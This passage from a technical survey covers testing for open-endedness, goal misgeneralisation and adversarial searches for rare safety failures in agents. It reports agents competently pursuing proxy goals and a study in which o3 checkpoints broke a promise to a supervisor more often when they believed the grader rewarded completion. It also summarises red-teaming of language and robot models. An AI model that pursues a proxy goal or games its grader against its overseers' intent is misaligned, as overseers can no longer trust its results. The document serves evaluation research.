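Sigaud and colleagues accept that their definition does not imply any progress in performance. They give the example of an agent that faces an endless supply of new goals because it has to count to one, then two, then three, and so on. Zhu and Van Roy make the same objection to Hughes and colleagues, arguing that an agent can keep producing novel, learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its results.

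*TerraLingua* (2026) offers some evidence that novelty and accumulated progress don't always increase together. Each simulation began with 20 language-model agents in a grid world, where they had to find food and could reproduce and leave written notes. A separate language model, with no influence on the world, scored each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against earlier notes and traced which notes built on which. Food was scarce in the main condition. In another, food was plentiful and the agents saw more of their own recent history. The table shows averages over five runs.

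| Measure | Scarce food | Plentiful food, longer history |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a novelty score above 4.2 | 0.21% | 1.06% |
| Longest chain of notes building on one another | 175 | 102 |
| Complexity of notes | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Steps before the run ended | 1,671 | 419 |

*TerraLingua* concludes that novelty must come with persistence, long lineages and rising complexity to count as cumulative development. The rule is sensible, but the paper's comparison supports it less strongly than it first appears. The populations with scarce food lasted four times as long, which gave their chains more time to grow. Longer runs also make high novelty scores rarer, because each note has more predecessors to differ from. For example, the note "Hello, I'm alive!" scored a full 5 at the first step of a run. Comparing the two conditions over the same number of steps would be fairer.

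Hughes and colleagues can partly answer the objection because the observer's loss determines which features matter. An observer who cares only about winning at Go can choose a loss that ignores changes in style. They concede, however, that novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a system has explored the whole problem. For example, other researchers found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat strong Go programs modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

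Zhu and Van Roy include reward in the definition itself, which restricts it to bandits. Sigaud and colleagues leave performance to separate measures and describe a test that Cartoni and Baldassarre proposed in 2018. The agent first explores an environment for a long time without rewards or goals, then attempts tasks drawn at random from the same environment. This measures how much useful knowledge the agent gained, but not whether its learning is open-ended. Measuring the stream and the agent's progress separately is the practical choice for most evaluators.

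### What to report from a finite run

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the observer could be people who rate the artefacts, a language model acting as judge, or a predictive model that learns from the artefacts as they arrive. Human ratings are the most relevant if the tasks are meant to be useful to people, but they are expensive. A predictive model's judgments are easier to reproduce exactly.

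Simpler scores capture only part of the definition. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores the last frame of a simulation as one minus its greatest similarity to any earlier frame. This measures visual novelty but not learnability. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) measures how far a particular observer's loss on an item falls after a short period of learning. The score is low for familiar items, where there is little to learn, and for noise that the observer can't learn quickly. Shannon entropy, by contrast, is highest for pure noise. But the drop in loss only measures learning of the item itself, not whether earlier tasks help with later ones.

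A tester can check both novelty and learnability by saving copies of a predictive model after, for example, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tasks and running every copy on samples of later tasks. The last task in a finite run has no later task that could be harder to predict, so the tester has to look for a rising trend in loss instead of applying the novelty condition literally. Suppose the copy from task 1,000 has a loss of 3.1 bits on tasks around number 5,000, 3.9 around 10,000 and 3.9 around 20,000. The stream kept getting less predictable until about task 10,000 and then stopped. If the copy from task 4,000 does better than the copy from task 1,000 on all three samples, learning from the earlier tasks helped the model predict later ones.

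The report should name the observer, the loss and the length of the run, and give these results with their uncertainty. It should also include the number of lasting new kinds of task, compared with the number in a shadow run, and the agents' results on fixed tests. Such data can support a claim like "Novelty was still rising after 20,000 tasks for this observer."

*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* lists five signs of stagnation in evolving populations: a lack of change, novelty, increasing complexity, ecosystem diversity and major transitions. In a stream of tasks, the first four could appear as an archive that hardly changes, new tasks that are no harder than older ones for saved observers, solutions that stop getting longer or more intricate, and a growing share of tasks from a few templates. A major transition is harder to define for tasks, but a run has probably not had one if no new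 kind of object, rule or goal ever appears.

Each sign can have more than one cause. If the loss stays high even as the observer sees more data, the stream may be noise or the observer may be too weak to follow it. Trying a stronger observer can help show which. If novelty levels off, the generator may have run out of possibilities, or the agent may have stopped improving, causing an adaptive generator to keep producing similar tasks. In AdA, a larger agent and a larger set of tasks each led to broader abilities. Rerunning a stalled system with one of these changes at a time would help show whether the agent or the task set was limiting it.

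## Testing whether an agent pursues the intended goal

An agent can do well on a steady supply of new tasks and still have learned the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and in nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost as much as going to the cheese. If the mouse learns to go to the corner, it will navigate there just as skilfully when the cheese is somewhere else, and miss the cheese.

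In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that happened to match the intended one in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct, since the agent had only ever received it for reaching the coin.

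An average success rate hides the problem when the proxy rarely fails. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of solvable mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner succeeds in at least 99 per cent of them. CVaR at 1 per cent would fall to about zero, which reveals a failure but not whether the mouse got lost or went to the corner.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

To find out which goal the mouse has learned, a tester needs mazes where going to the corner and going to the cheese have different results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines such levels by comparing optimal policies. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the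 best possible return under the intended goal.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the cheese is 10 steps from the start, and the corner is 10 steps away in the opposite direction. The best return is about 0.90, and a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0. The level is therefore C-distinguishing for any C below 0.90. If walls seal off the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because no policy can get any reward.

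Because the definition requires only "at least one policy", it counts a level as distinguishing even if walls seal off the corner but not the cheese. Every policy is then optimal for the proxy goal, since none can reach the corner. A corner-seeking mouse might do anything in such a level, including stumble on the cheese. In a useful test level, the mouse can reach both places, by separate routes.

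### Why a near-optimal average is not enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an agent that meets C-distinguishing levels more often in deployment (a share β of levels) than in training (a smaller share α). All other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy that meets this standard is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return under the intended goal. This policy follows the proxy goal everywhere. It loses no return on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

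Suppose that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, that training stops within 0.02 of the optimum, and that the best possible average is 0.90. An average of 0.88 is then enough for training to stop, and the corner-seeking mouse averages at least 0.89. If 90 per cent of deployment levels are distinguishing and C = 0.8, the same mouse loses more than 0.72 on average.

The theorem establishes only that training could stop at such a policy. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn.

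### What a small worst-case regret rules out

Now suppose that training minimises the largest regret instead, and stops at a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this policy's average return is within ε of the best possible on any distribution over the same level space. The proof is a short chain:

regret in deployment ≤ largest regret on any level ≤ smallest possible largest regret + ε = 0 + ε.

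The last step assumes that the agent observes the whole level, so that one policy can be optimal on every level and have zero regret. With ε = 0.02, the mouse loses at most 0.02 on average over any mixture of levels. A mixture can consist of just one level, so the limit applies to each level separately. A mouse that loses more than 0.8 on some levels exceeds this limit, however rare those levels are in training.

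The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so it also covers proxies the designer has not thought of. But the two theorems do not compare equal amounts of training. Getting within 0.02 of the optimum on the worst level is much harder than getting within 0.02 on average, and the theorem doesn't show that any practical method can do so on the worst level.

The guarantee depends on three further assumptions. The level space must contain the distinguishing levels that the agent will meet in deployment. The reward must be correct on those levels, which is easy to get wrong because designers tend to write rewards with ordinary cases in mind. The adversary that chooses the levels must also be strong. If it only finds levels whose regret is within η of the largest, the policy's tolerance grows from ε to ε + η, so a shortfall of 0.3 raises a tolerance of 0.02 to 0.32.

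When the agent sees only part of the level, the tolerance becomes ε + g, where

g = (smallest achievable worst-case regret over Θ) − (smallest achievable average regret in deployment).

When the level space includes the T-mazes, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 1. If the agent is deployed only in ordinary mazes that one policy could solve perfectly, g is 1 − 0 = 1. The best return in those mazes is 0.9, so a policy that solves none of them can still satisfy the bound. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues developed.

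Even a small tolerance can be unsafe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that distance from the optimum does not separate suboptimal results from harmful ones. They propose two other reference points: the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent, and the usually much lower value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the optimum is 1 and these values are 0.99 and 0.90, an agent that achieves 0.98 is within 0.02 of the optimum. But that is worse than not deploying the agent, and the loss is a ninth of the difference between the two reference points.

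### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of 13-by-13 maze.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Test level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
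| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, robust replay and ACCEL, which also edits the levels it has stored. They tested both regret-based methods with exact regret, which a graph algorithm computed for every level, and separately with an estimate. The estimate was the highest return the agent had ever obtained on the level minus its current average return on that level.

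Agents trained with domain randomisation followed the proxy in the corner and keys-and-chests tasks until about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing levels, where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough to stop agents from following the proxy. The training settings imply about 1.6 million levels per run in the corner and dish tasks. At 1 per cent, the agent in the corner task therefore trained on roughly 16,000 mazes with the cheese outside the corner and still learned to go to the corner.

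At the same 1 per cent share, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every share above zero. At the lowest share, its generator would have produced only about 16 new distinguishing levels in a run of a cheese task, but that was enough because ACCEL filled its store with edited copies of them. Robust replay with estimated regret was the least reliable of the regret-based methods overall.

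The regret-based runs took about twice as long because the program also had to play levels just to score them. But longer training does not seem to explain the difference. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained with domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. The agent gradually learned the intended goal when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, but when the share was lower it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

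Developers cannot assume that 1 or 10 per cent is a safe share for other tasks. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels. In the dish task, the agent's observations encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to make the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly reliable at small shares.

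In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. An agent seldom opens many chests by chance on a level with only three, so its highest return there is often far below the best possible. If it could open all three chests but has never opened more than one, the estimated regret is about zero, while the true regret is close to 2. On a level with ten chests, a few lucky episodes show how much higher the agent's return could be, so the estimate is higher. The method therefore favoured levels on which collecting keys worked well, and ACCEL's editing probably made this worse by producing more such levels. ACCEL succeeded when it used exact regret.

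The methods also need a way to reach distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could add walls or move the mouse but could not move the cheese out of the corner, so at a share of zero it never found a distinguishing level. With edits that could put the cheese anywhere, the agent learned the intended goal even at a share of zero.

A policy can score well on average across distinguishing levels and still fail on some of them. For the corner task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained policy from each setting on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Policies trained with the more advanced methods collected the cheese from more positions, but some policies failed when it was in particular cells.

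### Proposing proxies and building the levels

A tester who can't control an agent's training can use the same ideas. The tester first lists candidate proxies. The best place to find them is the training levels, where anything that nearly always accompanies the reward is a candidate. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal or that occur more often, such as keys that an agent must collect before it can open chests.

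The list should also include goals from earlier stages of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then, in most cases, another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. Language models have learned associations from much more training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but useless keys also influenced its behaviour.

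To tell some goals apart, a tester has to change something other than the layout, such as the episode length. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields it no longer needed. A tester who varied only the map and kept the 25-step episodes would have missed this. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved correctly.

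Test levels should also show which proxy the agent learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end of the level, since both led to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going right through it all 114 times it got there. They also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident, because a few collected coins are otherwise easy to mistake for evidence that the agent partly learned the intended goal.

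*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies the general problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. One environment is usually not enough, because many reward functions can explain the same actions. If the experimenter can freely choose how actions change the state, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to identify the reward function, apart from its units and zero point. If the experimenter must choose from a given set, repeatedly picking the most informative environment is close to the best strategy. For instance, if each environment rules out half the remaining candidates, three environments can reduce eight candidate goals to one. The theory assumes the agent behaves optimally, so a tester needs extra environments to allow for mistakes.

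### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it competently and was penalised repeatedly, which is a failure to pursue the intended goal. A random agent would have scored around zero, so the agent's skill at following made the result worse.

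Their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally suggest that a model is capable of a task if it can be tuned to do it much faster than it could be trained from scratch. A tester can therefore briefly retrain a copy of the agent on a few distinguishing levels. If the copy quickly learns to collect the cheese, the original agent probably already had the necessary skills.

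The main measurement is the return under each goal, whichever goal the agent was trained on. Suppose four mice produce these results:

| Mouse | Cheese return, ordinary levels | Cheese return, distinguishing levels | Corner return, distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | Pursues the cheese |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 | Pursues the corner |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Gets lost, or pursues a goal not on the list |
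| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | Lacks skill generally |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the same check. Agents that did badly on distinguishing levels generally did well on ordinary ones and had high returns under the proxy goal, so they had not simply failed to learn. The evidence is less exact for keys and chests, where a single proxy goal is hard to write down. The researchers instead counted the keys the agent carried, since carrying more than three is pointless when a level has only three chests.

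These returns need a baseline from an agent that acts at random. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used five-by-five mazes and found that even a random agent usually reached one of the objects before time ran out, so reaching an object in such a small maze shows little skill. The paper plots preference and capability on separate axes to distinguish an agent with a strong preference from one that wanders. Brown and Young also recorded how often the agent reached neither object. Without that record, an agent that reaches the dish in 10 per cent of episodes and the cheese in 5 per cent would seem to pursue the dish reliably, even though in most episodes it reaches neither.

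### When the proxy is the reward itself

A language model may learn to produce whatever it expects the grader, the program that marks its work, to reward. Ordinary distinguishing levels cannot reveal this. When the grader marks correctly, earning reward requires the same behaviour as doing what the developer intended, and any marking errors favour the model that seeks reward. A model that predicts the grader perfectly therefore has no regret on any level, as measured by the grader's marks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a wider range of training tasks may not remove the problem.

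One experiment kept the task the same and varied what a model believed about the grader. Researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

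The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

The documents had to contrast two authorities because documents about only one gave misleading results. When told only that EU law required a certain coding style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must want it too. Højmark and colleagues tested the contrastive version on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. This is good evidence that the method works where the answer is known, though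 each result applies only to the kind of task tested.

### Proxies nobody has thought of

Testers can only list the candidate proxies they think of. A search for high regret can expose a harmful proxy without such a list, because any harmful proxy causes a large shortfall on some level. This works only if the reward is correct and the search can reach that level. The blind spots in the corner task and the failure in keys and chests show that current searches miss some of these levels even in small mazes.

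Testers can also look for preferences without deciding in advance which ones to expect. Brown and Young put their agents in mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including objects with colours and shapes that the agents had never seen. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to give every object a single score. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. A tester could see an unexpected preference for crosses in such scores. But the method covers only the features that the tester varies, so a ranking of colours and shapes would not reveal a preference for the top-left corner.

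Evaluating mouse 3 in the table requires asking instead whether its behaviour looks directed at anything. Langosco and colleagues compared how probable a path would be for an agent heading for some square with how probable it would be for an agent with no goal. In a small grid world, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had lost its way. They didn't have to guess the square in advance because they treated every accessible square as a candidate. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to decide what the candidate goals should be.

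No test can detect a proxy that agrees with the intended goal on every level in the level space. Such a proxy does no harm on those levels, but it may once the space grows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer meant the agent to pursue the colour or the shape, and training did not distinguish between the two.

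## Searching for safety failures

A safety evaluation usually needs a representative sample of levels to estimate how often an agent fails. It also needs to find out whether the agent can fail in some dangerous way at all, which requires a search that concentrates on the levels most likely to cause such a failure.

### What 3,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose an agent passes all of 3,000 randomly drawn levels. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. The tester can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. With n tests and no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n. This bound applies only to the distribution that produced the test levels.

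Suppose the agent always fails in one small region of the level space, and a random test level has a probability of 0.00001 of falling in that region. The chance that 3,000 random levels all miss it is (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. Yet if the region were equally common in deployment, the agent would fail there about 10,000 times in a billion deployments. If the region were a hundred times more common in deployment than in the test, the agent would fail there about a million times.

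*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid trained to stay on its feet. A typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's whole training took, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall. In random tests of 50 versions of the agent, 36 never fell, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

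### Searching for likely failures

Aviation researchers had worked on rare failures before. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search used on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. A learning algorithm controls the random events in a simulator, in this case the pilots' manoeuvres while no warning is active. It receives a reward if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If they don't, it receives a penalty equal to the distance between them at their closest point. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the chosen event's probability, so improbable events lower its total reward more.

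The probability term keeps the search from finding only freak accidents. Some crash is nearly always possible, because an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. With the term, a crash that needs two events with a probability of 0.1 each (0.01 together) scores better than one that needs a single event with a probability of 0.001.

The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Another version runs the new system and an older one side by side, and looks for encounters in which only the new one fails. This helps developers find what an update has broken. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to self-driving cars, where deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search Lee and colleagues had used.

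Distance between aircraft is useful for guiding the search because it shrinks steadily as a collision approaches. Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no signal of failure, so they trained a network to predict failures from records of earlier, less capable versions of the same agent. Their search draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid, and from 1,000 to 5 for a simulated car.

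The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same way as its predecessors, so it could miss a weakness that appears only once an agent becomes capable, such as skilful pursuit of a proxy goal.

### Deciding what counts as a violation

A search tends to find whatever its failure rule rewards, including cases that nobody meant to include. In driving, the obvious rule is to count every collision, but a reckless enough driver can hit anyone. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, count a collision only if the other car left the tested car enough room to react. For two cars in the same lane, the required distance is

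d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + v_f · t + d_min.

Here v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a is the maximum braking (5 metres per second squared), t is the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and d_min is a margin of 5 metres. The required distance is 10 metres if both cars travel at 25 metres per second, and about 55 metres if the follower travels at 29 and the leader at 20. A collision is therefore invalid if a car cuts in 8 metres ahead at equal speed, but it may expose a real fault if the car cuts in at 12 metres and then brakes. These values suit a machine with very fast reactions and would be far too strict for a human driver.

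The search has two stages. First, an adversarial driver learns to cause collisions in a simulator. Its score rises as the gap falls below the safe distance, so a gap of 4 metres where 10 are required earns 0.6 at that time step. It also receives a bonus of 30 for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one. Next, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, varies the cars' starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. The simulator replays the adversary's recorded actions from each new start, while the tested car reacts to the new situation.

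Humeniuk and colleagues gave each method 4,000 test executions and repeated the comparison at least 10 times on two driving controllers. The two-step search found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than the learned adversary alone. The simulator is two-dimensional and each test involved only two cars, so the result provides little evidence about failures in perception or in dense traffic.

Counting only collisions as failures is also too narrow, because a car that doesn't move will rarely hit anything. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, and also counted it as a failure when the car got stuck or did not complete its journey.

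### Keeping failures that differ

Once a search has found a failure, it can easily keep finding the same one. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to predict which tests an agent will fail. In a simulated driving task, its genetic search produced an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of these were exact replays and only 3.8 were new. Ranking candidate tests with the same model found 12.2 new failures.

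Quality-diversity search addresses this by dividing the possible cases into cells and storing only the worst case found in each. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used it to search for weaknesses in TiZero, the football policy. They combined the 160 ball positions with 51 reference policies, which gave 8,160 cells. The reference policies were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its 45 days of training and three built-in bots.

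Each level sets the starting positions of the ball and 20 players. The search scores a new level by its estimated regret, which is the difference between the results of two short matches, averaged over four repetitions. In one match the reference policy plays TiZero, and in the other TiZero plays itself. A goal scored counts as 1 and a goal conceded as −1.

On random levels, the average regret was slightly below zero, so random testing would have suggested that TiZero had nothing to learn from any of these policies. But after 5,000 iterations of the search, which took about 8.5 days, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero on around 90 per cent of the levels found. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70 per cent of the time.

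In the stored matches, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, so they could not tackle an opponent who moved slowly with the ball. Samvelyan also used an archive search to find varied prompts that draw unsafe answers from language models. This method was used on Llama 3.

The choice of cells determines what kind of variety the search looks for. Ball position is easy to interpret, but two levels with the ball in the same place can expose quite different mistakes. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It defines cells by a numerical summary of the robot's policy in each environment and sums the highest failure rate from each cell, so similar environments in the same cell count only once.

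It is hard to predict which stored cases will lead to lasting discoveries. In tests with simulated arms and walking robots, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) found in *From Admission to Retention* that features associated with entering an archive were often also associated with being displaced from it later. Moderately favoring parents with the most promising features did no better than choosing parents at random, and strongly favoring them did worse.

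### How many failures are there?

Counts of distinct failures depend on how the tester groups them. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped collisions by their sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and reduced about 200 unique failures per controller to about 12 patterns. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used one language model to write traffic scenarios and a stronger one to redirect the search when it stalled. It reports about 404 failure clusters from about 408 collisions per run. Nearly every collision formed its own cluster because any new combination of positions and rough speeds for the two other cars counts as a new cluster.

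Grouping failures by root cause is more useful to a developer. Kim and colleagues ran 20,635 tests on Apollo and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they reduced to 156 distinct cases and then to 15 root causes. They patched four of the causes and the problems disappeared, which is strong evidence that those four groups reflected real faults in the software.

### Confirming failures and reporting the budget

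A search for failures picks out levels where the agent was unlucky as well as levels where it behaves badly. The same thing happens when a tester uses the same episodes to rank and score levels for CVaR. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy are equally good on some football level, and each scores in half of its matches and never concedes, so the true regret is zero. With four repetitions, chance will still produce an average regret of at least 0.5 about 14 per cent of the time. If the search tries ten such levels in one cell, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one will show an average regret that high, and the archive will keep it.

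The tester should therefore run every stored failure again with new random seeds and report how often it recurs. If the simulator is in doubt, the tester can try to reproduce the failure outside it. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), for example, compares a model's descriptions of rendered scenes with its descriptions of the same scenes rebuilt in the real world.

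A list of failures also means little unless readers know how much testing produced it. Ghazal and colleagues ran 45 rounds of 10 scenarios and repeated the whole search 10 times in each of two settings. Their method caused a collision in 90.8 per cent of scenarios, compared with 79.1 per cent for a genetic algorithm called PAFOT. But PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 against 136, so which method is better depends on whether the number of scenarios or the simulated time is limited. They did not measure the time or cost of running the language models.

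Comparisons of search methods should also count preparation time. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes. With training included, finding a failure was about 61 times faster.

### Changing the environment around a fixed task

Agents that use software tools can behave unsafely because of what they find in their environment, even when the request is harmless. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with more than 10,000 scenarios. Each has an ordinary task and a hidden safety criterion, which an automatic evaluator checks. The search keeps both fixed and changes only the environment that the agent can see, so a rise in unsafe behaviour cannot be due to a harder task or a stricter standard.

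The study tested 15 agent programs with five language models each, and compared its search, which changed the agent's surroundings, with one that varied only the instructions. Changing the surroundings exposed unsafe behaviour 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points more often in simple environments and 17.2 to 17.6 points more often in the most complex ones. Tests that only reword the request will probably miss more unsafe behaviour as agents take on longer jobs. The agent program also affected the results after controlling for the model and general ability, so a developer should test the complete product.

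A human audit found that 99.3 per cent of the sampled evaluators were correct, so faulty evaluators are unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. The audit does not show how often real users would encounter the environments that the search produced.

### Why a search's success rate is not a failure frequency

Ghazal and colleagues' 90.8 per cent measures how well their search works, not the chance of a crash on an ordinary drive. The aircraft tests allow a rough comparison between these two kinds of figure. Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in 18 per cent of the encounters they searched. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, the rate for a version of ACAS X was about 0.017 per cent. The versions and settings may have differed, but the search must account for most of this thousandfold gap.

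A tester can convert search results into a frequency if the search draws levels with known probabilities. Let P(θ) be the probability of a level in deployment and Q(θ) its probability in the search. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · P(θᵢ)/Q(θᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent failed in test i and 0 otherwise. Suppose ice covers 1 road in 10,000 but the search puts it on half the test roads. Each failure on ice then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If a car crashes in 400 of 1,000 tests, always on ice, the estimated crash rate is 400 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.008 per cent.

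Uesato and colleagues show that the failure rate can be estimated most precisely when Q is proportional to P(θ) · √f(θ), where f(θ) is the probability of failure on level θ. Relative to P, Q should therefore give a level with a 4 per cent risk twice as much weight as one with a 1 per cent risk. A tester who knew the risks and wanted to find a single failure as fast as possible would instead keep testing the riskiest level, but a good estimate of the failure rate has to cover every kind of failure. With their learned predictor in place of f, they could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent reliability, in 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

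If the predictor makes a dangerous region very unlikely to be selected, the estimate will usually be too low. The correction is seldom available for archive searches such as the football one. Their levels are repeatedly altered and selected, so nobody knows the probability of producing any particular level.

### When a search finds nothing

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) searches for scenarios that are both unsafe and unknown. Each one found becomes a known hazard that engineers can work on, but the search does not show how many remain.

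Lee and colleagues caution that in the 82 encounters where they found no near-collision, either none was possible or the search algorithm failed to find one. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, as a random sample with no failures would, because its tests are not independent draws from the deployment distribution. In one humanoid experiment, Uesato and colleagues replayed every starting position that had caused a fall in training. The agent had learned to handle all of them, though other starting positions could still make it fall.

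A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence of safety if it would usually find failures that exist. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous region exists. If the search would find such a region 60 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 29 per cent. If it would find the region 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

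The tester can estimate this detection rate by planting known faults in copies of the agent and counting how many the search finds. The estimate may be too optimistic, because people plant faults they can imagine. An agent that recognises the test may also behave better than usual. Running several different searches helps, since *DreamTest* found that the best search algorithm depended on the environment. A random sample is also worth running, because it gives a bound even if every search fails.

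### When unrealistic failures should count

Testers should discard failures caused by a broken simulator or a mistaken evaluator. The other cases depend on what the evaluation is for.

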